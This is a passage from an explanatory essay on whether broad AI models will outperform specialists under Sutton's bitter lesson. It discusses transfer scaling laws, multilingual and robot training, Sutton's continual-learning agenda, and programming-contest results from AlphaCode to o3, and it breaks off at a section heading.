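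The argument is also weaker for rare subjects. Branwen calculates that a model which always chose correctly between "he" and "she" would improve its average error by less than 0.02 bits per character over one that guessed. Rare subjects affect the average even less. If one character in ten thousand of the training text is about chess, improving the prediction of those characters by a full bit lowers the average error by 0.0001 bits. Training therefore does little to improve a broad model's chess until the model has learned almost everything more common, while a specialist trained only on chess gets the benefit of the whole bit. A large enough broad model may eventually learn chess well, but until then the specialist would have an advantage, and the premise does not establish how long that would last.

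Branwen took several doubts seriously, including that the necessary text might not exist and that a model might keep absorbing facts without learning to reason. He thought GPT-3 had largely answered them. More recent systems are still uneven. Econlib (2026) describes a January 2026 paper in which the economist Joshua Gans notes that a system can do excellently on one prompt and be confidently wrong on another that is worded slightly differently. A system that had learned one general skill should not be so sensitive to wording. But Gans was using this observation to build an economic model and did not measure how far skills carry over between domains. Direct measurements are mixed even for Gato. Training on everything helped it with some new tasks but seemed to hurt it in a boxing game.

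### Tasks that have no specialist

Brown and colleagues observe that people want help with language tasks ranging from correcting grammar to critiquing a short story, and that it would be hard to collect a large set of labelled examples for each. People also mix tasks, for instance by doing a sum in the middle of a conversation. A thousand skills can be paired in 499,500 ways, which is too many to train a specialist model for each pair.

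This premise seems to me the most secure of the four. GPT-3 and its successors showed that a broad model can follow instructions for a task its developers never prepared it for. Gato, however, did not support the premise. When Reed and colleagues showed it demonstrations of unfamiliar environments, it did not do significantly better than without them. They thought the likely reason was that Gato could take in only 1,024 tokens at once, and they had to train it further instead.

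When a general model does a job for which there is no specialist, its success does not show whether it would have beaten one. If the job becomes valuable enough, somebody may train a specialist. Mixed requests are a better argument for breadth, because even a collection of specialists needs something to interpret the request and divide up the work. That coordinator has to be broad, though it does not have to be the best at any of the parts.

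### Why broad training need not produce one broad winner

If the premises about data and shared skills are correct, training on many domains is worthwhile, but a developer can do that and then specialize the model. Developers were already doing this when GPT-3 appeared. Many of the fine-tuned models it was compared with had also been trained on broad collections of text before being adapted to one task, and these adapted models usually outperformed it. Brown and colleagues did not fine-tune GPT-3, but they called doing so a promising direction. Reed and colleagues found that Gato could match an expert's performance at stacking particular blocks after further training on ten demonstrations, and exceed it after a hundred or a thousand.

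An improvement in the general model therefore also improves the specialists made from it. On any one task, the best adapted version should be at least as good as the general model, because the developer could keep the original if fine-tuning made it worse. Broad models could still overtake specialists trained from scratch, as the single-model reading predicts. To show that they will overtake every specialist, supporters of that reading would have to argue that adaptation eventually stops being worth the effort.

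Brown and colleagues give one reason to think the lesson extends to models. A powerful model trained on a narrow set of examples can pick up accidental patterns in them, so its score on a test made of similar examples may exaggerate how well it does the job. A medical model, for example, might learn how one hospital words its reports and then do badly at another. A general model could therefore score lower on such a test and still be more useful in practice. Checking this would require comparing the two models on cases collected separately from the specialised model's training data.

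## Sutton's own view: agents that learn from experience

Sutton thinks the bitter lesson points towards agents that never stop learning from their own experience. He doubts that language models are a good example of the lesson, though people often cite it as a reason to keep making them bigger. Language models are still the best evidence that one network can do many kinds of work.

### Whether language models follow the lesson

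The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutton about this in a September 2025 interview, *Richard Sutton*. Sutton replied that language models use massive computation, as the winning methods in his essay did, but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". More human text makes them better. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them, which would make language models another case of human knowledge helping at first and then holding the field back.

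Sutton presents this as a forecast. According to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), he told an MIT audience that it remains to be seen whether an opposing approach will supersede language models. He also told Patel that the bitter lesson describes about 70 years of history and need not hold for the next 70.

One of his reasons is that human data will run out. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that developers have already used, or soon will have used, most of the data that could improve a strong model in mathematics, coding and science. They add that a model can't learn from human data what no human has discovered. Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs by people,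 then generated 100 million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs.

A computer can check AlphaProof's formal proofs quickly and with certainty, but most fields have no such check. Elsewhere, Silver and Sutton want agents to learn from measured results, such as a student's exam marks or the strength of a new material, which can take a long time to arrive. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that a new drug would still need real-world trials, and suggest that such delays might usefully slow AI's self-improvement. The delays also weaken the link with the bitter lesson. That lesson relies on computation becoming exponentially cheaper, which speeds up the games AlphaZero learns from but not a patient's recovery.

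Sutton's other main reason is that language models stop learning when training ends. "Their weights never change," he told Sequoia Capital in 2026. Patel, summarizing Sutton's case in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, connects this to the bitter lesson by noting that most of the computation used on a language model goes into running it, and the model learns nothing from that. Sutton's interviewers mentioned an exception, the coding tool Cursor, whose autocomplete model is updated from use. Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student and now his business partner, accepted the example but called the method inefficient, because it pools data from thousands of users and cannot teach one person's copy something specific.

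Sutton also objects that language models have no goal, so ordinary conversation provides no feedback on whether they said the right thing. This objection is more convincing for a model trained only to predict text than for one that developers have also rewarded for correct answers. Patel pointed out that a model of the second kind had reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case because the consequences of a step follow from known rules, whereas an agent has to learn how the physical world behaves.

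### Rogers on whose knowledge counts

Rogers doubts that many language researchers hold the "hard" reading, that scale is all anyone needs. Sutton doesn't hold it either. He told Sequoia Capital that AI does need "fancy algorithms", but ones that improve with computation. The more interesting question is whether language models support Rogers's "soft" reading, that approaches based on computation have beaten those based on human knowledge.

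Rogers argues that language models may go against the bitter lesson. She points out that Sutton warns researchers against building in their own knowledge of a domain. A developer can heed that warning by writing no rules of grammar, and still rely on human knowledge by training the system on text that other people wrote with great care. She argues that scaling has made language models more dependent on such human work.

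Rogers thinks Sutton's use of chess and Go misled readers. A chess or Go program can generate its own games, choose which positions to learn from, and get equally reliable information from each. But a person has to write a text, and its quality depends on why they wrote it. A language model can generate more examples of what a summary looks like, but not the facts that belong in one.

Rogers and Sutton therefore agree that language models depend on human knowledge, but disagree about whether AI can escape this dependence. She considers it unavoidable wherever human knowledge is a large part of what the system models. A chess program can discover a good opening by playing itself, but it could never learn what a new slang word means or what a court decided last week that way.

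Silver and Sutton's partial answer is that experience can include interacting with people, so an agent could learn the new word by talking to someone who uses it. But that person would still be supplying the knowledge, so Rogers would be right about its source even if Sutton were right about how best to learn it. She also raises a practical problem with learning by trial and error. AlphaZero could lose a million games without harming anyone, but if a company's customer service chatbot learned this way, its errors would harm customers.

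### Patel's reply: human text as a starting point

Patel agrees that future systems will have to learn from experience, but he sees no reason why they can't begin as language models. He borrows the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever's comparison of human text to fossil fuels. The supply is limited, but people could not have got from water wheels to solar panels without burning coal and oil.

Patel's best argument is that a model needs training on human text before it can learn from rewards. A network that produces random text will practically never write a working program, so it will have almost no rewards to learn from. After training on human text, it succeeds some of the time, and rewards can then improve it. Patel says developers could not have trained models to build whole applications without this first stage.

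Both sides can cite DeepMind's Go programs. AlphaGo learned from human games and still became better than any human. AlphaZero learned without them and became better still. Patel concludes that, at sufficient scale, human data stop helping much but need not do harm. Go is also unusually easy to learn from scratch, because when a random player faces a copy of itself, one of them wins, so even the first game provides something to learn from. A system that starts by writing random code has no such opponent. AlphaProof, which Silver and Sutton chose as their example of learning from experience, began with human proofs, as Patel would recommend.

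Sutton had already answered a version of this argument in the interview. He repeated his essay's point that human knowledge need not hold a system back, but added that in practice it always has. He speculated that this happens because researchers become attached to the knowledge. If he is right, there is more reason to worry about research groups than about any particular network. A group that avoided this attachment could presumably start from human text without harm.

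By 2026 the two sides were closer than the interview suggests. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that existing knowledge and new learning "should be friends", and Javed said that developers could train a system in advance as much as they wanted if it kept learning afterwards. They still disagree with Patel about whether today's models can be the starting point. Patel thinks developers might be able to add continual learning to a language model, for example by letting it decide when to train itself further, although he says he is agnostic about how well this would work. Javed thinks they would have to train a new model from scratch, using algorithms that learn how to learn as well as what to know. Neither has a large working system as evidence for his view.

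Patel has also accepted a good deal of Sutton's criticism. He notes that a model rewarded only for its final result learns roughly one bit, success or failure, from an attempt that may run to tens of thousands of tokens, whereas an animal learns from everything it sees along the way. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* argues that if models will soon learn on the job, developers have little reason to train them now in skills such as using Excel.

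### The big world hypothesis

Sutton's belief that learning must never stop is based on what he and his colleagues call the big world hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, the world is far more complex than any agent, so an agent can only have a rough approximation of it. The agent should therefore keep adjusting its approximation to fit the part of the world it is in, even if this makes the approximation less accurate elsewhere.

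Suppose a world has 100 towns, and an agent needs 1,000 facts to do its job in each town, with no facts shared between towns. The agent's memory holds only 1,000 facts. If developers fill the memory before they know where the agent will work, it will hold on average 1% of the facts the agent needs, whichever facts they choose. An agent that can replace its facts after it arrives will eventually have all 1,000 that it needs.

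A hundred times as much memory would remove this advantage, as long as the facts never changed. Sutton thinks bigger computers won't solve the problem, because the world contains other agents whose minds are as complex as the agent's own. If computers improve, the other artificial agents that an agent has to deal with will become more complex too. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) makes a related point more formally. Earlier versions of the hypothesis imposed a limit on the agent's size, which made them awkward to apply to systems that keep growing. The paper instead treats the agent as part of the environment it is trying to understand, which constrains the agent whatever its capacity.

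The hypothesis is plausible, but it leaves open how much of what an agent needs to know is local. If 950 of the 1,000 facts were the same in every town, a fixed agent could store those and arrive with 95% of what it needed. That would make a broad, unchanging model quite useful, and much of language, science and programming does seem to be the same everywhere. Sutton's examples, however, are of local knowledge. He told Patel that people become useful in a job by learning things nobody could have taught them in advance, such as what their colleagues and clients like.

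A user can also put local facts into a language model's prompt, which lets it adapt without changing its parameters. Javed accepts that some knowledge can stay in the prompt, but thinks deeper changes need new parameters. He gives the example of people who lose proprioception, the sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they can relearn by watching their feet. It's hard to imagine someone relearning to walk by reading a page of notes before each step. Learning a client's preferences is much more like reading notes, so Javed's objection is stronger for some jobs than for others.

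### OaK: a design for continual learning

OaK, short for "options and knowledge", is the design Sutton proposes for such an agent. An option is a way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop. Knowledge is what the agent learns about where its options lead. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), the summary of a lecture he gave that August, describes a cycle of five steps. Sutton illustrates the idea with a baby playing with toys, and the steps might go like this for a rattle:

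1. The baby notices a feature of its experience, such as the rattle's sound.
2. It sets itself the problem of making the sound happen again.
3. It learns an option that solves the problem, which is to grasp the rattle and shake it until it hears the sound.
4. It learns to predict the option's results, such as how long the shaking takes and what happens afterwards.
5. It uses these predictions in a plan, for instance to get a parent's attention.

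The solutions provide material for new features, so the agent can build more and more abstract ideas without anyone choosing them for it. galtay, a blogger who attended the lecture, records that the design should contain "nothing specific to any world" and that the agent should acquire its knowledge while it runs, not in a special training phase. In the MIT lecture, Sutton imagined that the core of such a design might take only five pages of code.

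For now, OaK is a plan, and it needs a network that can learn continually, which ordinary networks do badly. When developers train a network on something new, it often loses what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Over time it may also lose its ability to learn anything new. To prevent forgetting, Sutton proposes giving every parameter its own learned step size, which controls how far a new example can move that parameter. Most parameters would then hardly move, so the network would keep its old knowledge. To keep the network able to learn, he and his colleagues developed continual backprop, an algorithm that regularly adds new units with random parameters.

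Sutton thinks these ideas are promising but not yet sufficient. In May 2026 he said that the lack of reliable continual learning was "the principal reason why I can't show you large scale examples". According to galtay, Sutton's progress chart for OaK included a category for parts with "lots of ideas, but no specific proposal". There is therefore no evidence yet of how well OaK scales with computation, the property that matters most under the bitter lesson.

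Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab in 2026 to pursue this research, after leaving John Carmack's company Keen Technologies, as BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* reported. They hope eventually to run an agent with a trillion parameters on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. Javed says this is impossible with current technology but could be feasible in five to ten years. Silver has also left Google DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence, which Fortune (2026) lists among several new laboratories working on continual learning.

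### What this implies for breadth

Patel asked Sutton about MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that also learned Atari games. The philosopher Toby Ord had told Patel that MuZero was a general framework for training specialized systems, since each game needed its own system. Sutton replied that the idea was "totally general" and that MuZero's developers had not tried to make one agent for all the games. He said that a person lives in one world, and that chess and Atari are different situations within it, not separate tasks.

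So Sutton does not appear to want a collection of narrow specialists. Silver and Sutton expect future agents to combine AlphaZero's ability to discover things for itself with the breadth of language models. They mention that developers could build a separate agent for each measurable goal, but they sketch a single agent whose reward changes with what its user wants. The reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps if the user asks to get fitter, or on exam results if the user asks to learn Spanish.

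However, Sutton also expects each agent to learn behaviour specific to its environment. Together, these statements suggest a general design that produces many different agents, each able to do many kinds of task but knowledgeable mainly about its own surroundings. This is an inference, as Sutton does not discuss the choice between the methods-only and single-model readings. For example, two household agents might both cook, shop and make repairs, but each would need some time to learn about the other's home before taking over there.

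Sutton's view doesn't fit either reading neatly. One general method would produce many trained agents, as in the methods-only reading, but nobody would devote each agent to a single domain, which is what Goldfeder and colleagues recommend. Each agent would be broad, as in the single-model reading, yet no one model would be the best choice everywhere. An agent that spent its whole life on protein folding would presumably become a specialist, because proteins would be its environment.

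However, Sutton told Patel that developers could copy an experienced agent as the starting point for the next one, which would be a "huge savings" compared with starting every agent from scratch. An agent might also send out copies of itself to study different subjects and then absorb what they learned. If that worked well, one central mind could become very broad, which would make the single-model reading more plausible. But Sutton isn't sure it would work, because a copy might change too much to merge back in, or might bring back something harmful that took over the original. And if the big world hypothesis is right, even the merged mind would have room for only a small part of what its copies had encountered.

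It also matters whether learning one thing helps an agent with another. Sutton told Patel that "we're not seeing transfer anywhere" and that networks generalize well only because researchers keep adjusting them until they do. If so, it will be hard to make any single network broadly capable, including one built to Sutton's own design. Patel objected that language models had progressed from simple sums to Olympiad problems, which looks like generalization. Sutton answered that nobody really knows what those models had already seen in training. That is a fair reason to doubt Patel's example, but it is equally a reason to doubt that transfer is absent. Only experiments with known training data can show whether the models generalized or had already seen similar problems.

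## Whether training on many domains helps or hurts in each one

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, used Shakespearean sonnets to explain the case for broad training. If developers had a trillion sonnets, he guessed, the best way to build a sonnet-writing system would be to train it only on them. Because far fewer exist, developers do better to train a model on all kinds of English first and then on sonnets. The model can learn grammar and vocabulary from ordinary prose, and needs the sonnets only to learn what is distinctive about them. Garfinkel added that this argument is about training, and that the system people finally use could still be one that only writes sonnets.

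In his example, ordinary English provides positive transfer, which means that training on one domain improves performance in another. With a trillion sonnets to learn from, training on ordinary English would at best waste computation, and it might cause negative transfer, which makes performance worse.

### How domains help or interfere with each other

For each batch of examples, the training program calculates a gradient, which describes how the network's error would change if each parameter moved slightly, and then adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. When the examples come from two domains, the program combines their gradients. If the gradients point in similar directions, training on one domain also improves the other, but if they point in opposite directions, progress in one domain undoes progress in the other. Goldfeder and colleagues attribute negative transfer to these conflicting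 gradients and to competition for capacity, since a network has a limited number of parameters and the domains may need them for different things.

A simple case shows when sharing is worthwhile. Suppose two tasks share one parameter, whose best value is 0 for the first task and 1 for the second. The developers have to estimate these values from noisy examples, each equal to the task's best value plus a random error with variance 10. If they average *n* examples from one task, the expected squared error is 10/*n*. If they pool *n* examples from each task, the random part of the error halves to 5/*n*, but the estimate centres on 0.5, which adds 0.25 to the error for both tasks.

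With ten examples per task, separate estimates have an error of 1 and the pooled estimate has an error of 0.75, so sharing helps. With a hundred examples per task, the separate estimates' error falls to 0.1 and the pooled estimate's only to 0.3, so sharing hurts. If the tasks' best values were closer together, sharing would keep helping up to a larger number of examples. A larger network could also avoid the compromise by giving each task its own parameter where the best values differ and sharing only the parameters whose best values are the same across tasks.

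The no-free-lunch theorem does not specify how similar real domains are or how much data they have, so researchers have had to measure transfer by experiment.

### How much domain data pretraining can replace

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, put a number on the benefit of training on other data first, which researchers call pretraining. At OpenAI, they trained networks of many sizes to predict code in the programming language Python. Some networks saw only Python. Others first learned from English text, or from an equal mix of English text and code in other programming languages, before the researchers fine-tuned them on Python. For each pretrained network, the researchers worked out how much extra Python a network of the same size would have needed to do equally well without pretraining. When Python was scarce, the answer fitted a simple formula:

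D_T = *k* · (D_F)^α · *N*^β

D_T is the number of characters of Python that pretraining replaces, D_F is the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning, and *N* is the number of parameters, excluding those that encode vocabulary and position. The researchers estimated *k*, α and β from their experiments. For pretraining on English, *k* is 19,000 and α is 0.18. For the mix of English and non-Python code, *k* is 210,000 and α is 0.096. In both cases, β is 0.38.

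For a network with 100 million parameters, pretrained on English and then trained on a million characters of Python, D_T is 19,000 × 1,000,000^0.18 × 100,000,000^0.38. That is 19,000 × 12.0 × 1,096, or about 250 million characters. The pretraining helps as much as adding 250 times the Python the developers have. The table repeats the calculation for smaller and larger amounts of Python.

| Python available (characters) | Python replaced by pretraining on English | Python replaced by pretraining on English and other code |
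|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 165 million (1,650 times the Python available) | 695 million (6,950 times) |
| 1 million | 250 million (250 times) | 867 million (867 times) |
| 10 million | 379 million (38 times) | 1.08 billion (108 times) |

In the English column, the amount replaced grows by only about half with each tenfold increase in Python, so the benefit relative to the available data falls by a factor of six to seven. The formula is approximate. For a network with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, Hernandez and colleagues observed a benefit of roughly 1,000 times the available data, whereas the formula gives about 475. The formula also applies only when the developers have no more than a tenth of the Python they would need to come within 1% of the best possible result for a network of that size.

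Code in other programming languages is closer to Python than English is, and it helped more. Even so, adding it multiplied the benefit by only about ten when the network had seen almost no Python. The researchers inferred that Python code is much better training data for Python than code in other languages is, and recommend training only on the domain of interest where possible. This agrees with Garfinkel's guess about a trillion sonnets.

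The exponent β matters most for the bitter lesson, because it implies that a network with ten times as many parameters gets about 2.4 times as much from the same pretraining. When Hernandez and colleagues held the amount of Python fixed and made the networks larger, those trained only on Python eventually stopped improving, while the pretrained ones kept improving. So when a domain's data have run out, extra compute does little for a network trained only on that domain, but it still helps one that was first trained on broader data.

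The result reversed for small networks when Python was plentiful. Networks with about a million parameters did better without pretraining once they had more than about 100 million characters of Python. The pretrained ones never caught up, even with far more data than they should have needed. Hernandez and colleagues call this "ossification", because the pretrained parameters seem to have become hard to change. They did not check whether better training settings would prevent it, and they thought larger networks might behave differently.

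Their experiments covered only one target, Python, and most of their comparisons don't count the compute used for pretraining. Pretraining may also help only up to a limit, however much of it is done. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) proposes estimating this limit, which it calls the transfer gap, by fitting a similar formula and calculating its prediction for infinite pretraining data. Developers could use the estimate to decide whether to collect more data from their own domain or to pretrain for longer.

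### One model for many languages

Translation allows a direct comparison between a broad model and specialists, because researchers can train one model for all languages or a separate one for each. Google's *GShard* (2020) trained models to translate 100 languages into English, with billions of examples for some languages and tens of thousands for others. It scored the results with BLEU, which measures how closely a translation's wording matches a human translation, on a scale from 0 to 100.

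| | Parameters | Average BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| 100 separate models, one per language | 40 billion in total | 30.8 |
| One model that uses all its parameters for every language | 2.3 billion | 36.9 |
| One mixture-of-experts model | 37 billion | 39.0 |
| The largest mixture-of-experts model | 600 billion | 44.3 |

A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and learns to send each token to only one or two of them in a layer. The 37-billion-parameter version was slightly smaller than the 100 separate models combined, yet it scored 8.2 points higher on average. This is good evidence that breadth can help when the total size is fixed. But the models did not have equal training compute, and the average counts every language equally, so large gains in languages with little data can hide small gains or losses in others. The researchers expected languages with plentiful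 data to do worse in a shared model unless it was made larger.

Their other comparisons fit that expectation. In a shallow version of the model, increasing the number of experts per layer from 128 to 512 raised the average by 3.3 points, and increasing it again to 2,048 added only 1.3. Separate experts give each language more capacity but reduce what it can learn from the others. Extra experts mainly helped the languages with the most data, while languages with little data depended more on sharing. The 2.3-billion-parameter model, which shares all its parameters across languages, had its largest advantage over the smallest mixture-of-experts model in the languages with the fewest examples.

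In *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) kept the size of the network fixed while increasing the number of training languages from 7 to 100. They trained each network to fill in missing words, then tested whether it could tell if one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Going from 7 to 15 languages improved accuracy, especially in languages with little text. Adding more languages after that lowered accuracy in all of them. Average accuracy was 71.8% with 7 languages and 67.7% with 100. Researchers now call this loss the curse of multilinguality.

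When the team made the network wider, a 30-language version matched the 7-language one, but a 100-language version still did not. The network's limited capacity explained only part of the shortfall. All the languages also had to share a vocabulary of 150,000 word pieces, which left fewer for each language as more languages were added.

Conneau and colleagues also compared a seven-language model with seven single-language models. In English, with the same task examples, the single-language model scored 86.7% and the seven-language model 85.7%. But after training on translated examples as well, covering all seven languages, the seven-language model averaged 80.0%, against 77.5% for the single-language models. It beat the single-language model by 0.5 points in English and by 6.4 in Urdu. Being able to use translated examples is an advantage of breadth, although it also gave the seven-language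 model more training examples for the task.

More capacity eventually removed the disadvantage in English. *Larger-Scale Transformers for Multilingual Masked Language Modeling* (2021) reports that a multilingual model with 10.7 billion parameters outperformed RoBERTa-Large, an English-only model, on English tests. The multilingual model was about thirty times as large, so an English-only model of the same size might well have scored higher.

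### What it takes to add languages

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, used 774 training experiments, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, to study transfer between languages. They included the number of languages, *K*, in the usual formula for a network's error:

*L* = *E* + *A* · *K*^φ / *N*^α + *B* · *K*^ψ / *D*^β

Here *D* is the amount of data per language, and the exponents α and β differ from those in the transfer formula above. The researchers estimated φ at 0.11 and ψ at −0.04. With 100 languages, the part of the error due to limited model size is therefore about 66% larger than with one language, and the part due to limited data is about 17% smaller. Each language gets less of the model's capacity, but the model also learns things from the other languages that it would otherwise need more data to learn.

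According to the formula, covering four times as many languages without losing quality takes 1.4 times as many parameters and 2.74 times as much total data. Compute grows with the product of the two, so it rises to about 3.8 times as much. Four separate models would need 4 times as much, so the broad model saves about 4% of the compute. If the formula holds from one language to 100, the saving rises to about 13%.

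These savings are small. When every language has enough text, one broad model and a set of specialists need nearly the same amount of compute to reach the same standard. The formula leaves out what happens when developers run out of text in a language and have to repeat it, so it probably understates the benefit for languages with little text. It also describes an average. Longpre and colleagues found that multilingual training was less efficient than single-language training, and that the loss was largest for English.

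The benefit also depends on which languages a developer combines. Longpre and colleagues compared models trained on equal amounts of two languages with a model trained on 42 billion tokens of one. If the second language made no difference, the two-language model would need 84 billion tokens in total to predict the first language equally well. Related languages such as Spanish and Portuguese helped each other, but the average pair interfered with each other even when the languages shared a script, and more when they didn't. One language could also help another without being helped in return. The researchers tested 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest from other measurements.

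Urdu and Pashto, which have relatively little text, showed negative transfer with every other language in this study. Urdu's result is surprising because it gained a lot in the experiment by Conneau and colleagues, but that experiment measured accuracy on a task for which translated examples were available, while this study measured how efficiently a model learned to predict text. Having little text does not by itself ensure that a language will benefit from training with others.

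Longpre and colleagues also compared models with 2 billion parameters trained from scratch on a single language with models of the same size trained on that language after multilingual pretraining. Given the same amount of training on that language, the models with multilingual pretraining were better at first, but the ones trained from scratch overtook them after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. The researchers had no clear explanation for this, though it resembles the ossification that Hernandez and colleagues saw in small networks.

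The comparison equalizes only the compute used after multilingual pretraining. This is reasonable for a developer who can download a multilingual model for free, or who can spread its cost over many languages. For a developer who had to pay for the multilingual model and wanted only one language, training from scratch would become the better choice sooner.

*There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (Bafna, Verma and colleagues, 2026) proves that, despite these losses, the embeddings of one model can easily accommodate many languages. An embedding is the list of numbers a model uses to represent a word or sentence, and items with similar meanings get similar lists. The proof requires every language to preserve the same pattern of similarities between concepts, and every word to be closer to its translations than to any word with another meaning. It meets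 both requirements by combining the numbers for a concept with a short tag for the language. The number of tags a model can distinguish grows exponentially with their length, so 30 extra numbers are enough for 7,000 languages.

Bafna and colleagues conclude that the observed losses come from data and training conditions. If they are right, better training could remove some of the disadvantage of breadth without a much larger model. But their proof assumes that all languages express the same concepts, so it would not apply to domains like chess and protein folding, which share few concepts. A model also has to learn each language's grammar and vocabulary, which requires more than a language tag.

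### One model for many robots

Transfer between robots is harder, because two robots may see the same cup but need different movements to pick it up. *Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023) combined 60 datasets from 22 kinds of robot, with more than a million recorded sequences of movement. The researchers trained two existing network designs on data from nine robot arms, and compared them with networks trained only on data from the setting in which they were tested. They report that several robots performed better thanks to data from the others. The networks trained on all nine arms had more data as well as more varied data, so the comparison does not show whether an equal amount of extra data from the same robot would have helped more.

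Each network controlled a robot through seven numbers, which described the movement and rotation of its hand and how far to open the gripper. O'Neill and colleagues aligned these numbers only roughly across robots. The numbers were positions for some robots and speeds for others, and the directions could differ too, so the same output could produce very different motions.

Pretraining on data from different robots can cause negative transfer, meaning that it lowers performance on the target tasks. *Unify Robot Actions in Camera Frame* (2025) pretrained a network on such data in simulation, left each robot's commands in their original form, and then trained the network on the target tasks. After 100,000 steps it scored 36.1%, while a network without pretraining scored 42.4%. The paper attributes the gap to the commands' inconsistent meanings. Two robots in similar situations would need different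 numbers for the same movement, so their examples would pull the network's parameters in opposite directions. When the commands instead described every movement relative to the camera, pretraining no longer lowered the score.

How related two domains are depends partly on how engineers represent them. *LAP* (2026) presents a network that learned to predict robot movements expressed in ordinary language, and reports that it was the first of its kind to work well on new robots without further training. The paper concludes that putting every robot's commands into one format is not enough by itself to achieve this.

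Even when a network transfers well, engineers may still have a lot to do. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (Domae, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 robot systems or groups of methods and classified what they share between robots and what work remains on each new one. Plans and object recognition are relatively easy to reuse. Controlling an arm depends much more on its particular joints and gripper, and engineers often have to calibrate it and test how it touches and holds things. Domae and colleagues point out that two systems can reach the same success rate after very different amounts of this work. A general robot model's score may therefore depend partly on specialization that the score does not measure.

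### When breadth helps

Training on many domains helps a given domain most when that domain has little data of its own, the other domains are closely related to it, and the model has spare capacity. More compute will change only some of these conditions.

Scaling will certainly provide more capacity. Longpre and colleagues found that multilingual models did worse than single-language models of the same size, but that the gap shrank as both grew. This trend favours the single-model reading, although it comes from one kind of domain and from models that are small by current standards.

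More compute also lets a model use more data, so any one domain is more likely to have too little. As networks grow, more domains should therefore benefit from outside data, except those where a system can generate its own.

But more compute does not make unrelated domains more related. A large enough model might learn both to predict protein structures and to fold laundry without much interference, though neither skill would help much with the other. A developer who wanted only one of them would have no reason to train a model on both.

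Most of this evidence also concerns broad training, which, as Garfinkel pointed out, can still produce a narrow system. Hernandez and colleagues, for example, finished by training their networks only on Python. The *GShard* experiment comes closer to testing a single broad model, since one network translated all 100 languages without being adapted to any of them. But that network only did translation, and it was compared only with models trained from scratch. A harder test would have compared it, for each language, with a copy of itself trained further on that language alone.

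## General models against specialists in programming, mathematics, medicine and finance

The usual examples of general language models overtaking specialists come from programming contests, mathematical proof, medical exams and financial text. These cases bear more directly on the dispute than Deep Blue's match against Kasparov, because the losing systems had mostly learned their skills too. But the general models that won were usually newer, often had more compute, and sometimes had trained heavily on the same subject.

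### From AlphaCode to o3

In a programming contest, entrants write programs that must pass hidden tests within a time limit. DeepMind built AlphaCode for such contests by training a transformer on 715 gigabytes of public code and then fine-tuning it on past contest problems (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022, *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*). For each new problem, AlphaCode wrote a very large number of programs, discarded those that failed the examples in the problem statement, grouped the rest by what they did, and submitted at most ten.

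In ten simulated contests on the website Codeforces, AlphaCode finished on average in the top 54.3% of entrants, just below the middle, with an estimated rating of 1238. Models trained only on public code could solve very few contest problems, so the specialized training was essential at the time.

Three years later, OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compared a specialist with the general models that came before and after it. The earlier general model, o1, is a language model that OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. The specialist, o1-ioi, is a version of o1 with extra training on programming and a hand-designed strategy for the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students. The later general model, o3, had more reinforcement learning than either but no such strategy.

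| System | What it had | Codeforces rating | Percentile among contestants |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No training to reason at length | 808 | 11th |
| o1 | Reinforcement learning to reason at length | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, model only | More training on programming | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi with a simple filter | Rejection of programs that failed the public tests | 2092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi with its full strategy | Hand-designed selection of programs | 2214 | 98th |
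| o3, early version | More reinforcement learning, no hand-designed strategy | 2724 | 99.8th |

An early version of o1 had a rating of 1258, so by 2024 a general model had roughly caught up with AlphaCode, although the two systems faced different contests. OpenAI then turned o1 into o1-ioi by training it further on programming, which added 134 points, and by adding hand-designed procedures for choosing which programs to submit, which added another 407. Most of o1-ioi's advantage over o1 therefore came from these procedures rather than the specialized training.

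Each IOI problem has several parts that earn points separately, so o1-ioi generated 10,000 programs for each part. It also wrote test inputs, and the system grouped programs that gave the same outputs on them. The system then ranked the groups using a formula whose weights the researchers had tuned on earlier olympiads, and submitted up to 50 programs per problem, the same limit as for human contestants. At the 2024 olympiad it scored 213 points out of 600, which put it in the 49th percentile. Submitting 50 randomly chosen programs per problem would have earned about 156.

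OpenAI later tried o3 on the same six problems. It generated 1,024 programs for each whole problem, and the researchers submitted the 50 that took the most computation to generate. With this simple rule, o3 scored 395.64 points, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. o3 had also developed its own checking method during training. It wrote a slow program that was easy to get right, then compared its outputs with those of the faster program intended for submission.

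This is good evidence that learning can replace a hand-designed strategy, which both readings of the bitter lesson predict. It is weaker evidence against specialized models. OpenAI trained o3 with much more compute than o1, and the version tested on the olympiad problems also had more recent training data, though OpenAI checked that the problems were not in it. OpenAI did not report results for o3 with o1-ioi's extra programming training or selection strategy. Either addition could have improved on o3 alone, in which case specialization would still have been useful.

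### Contest results in 2025 and 2026

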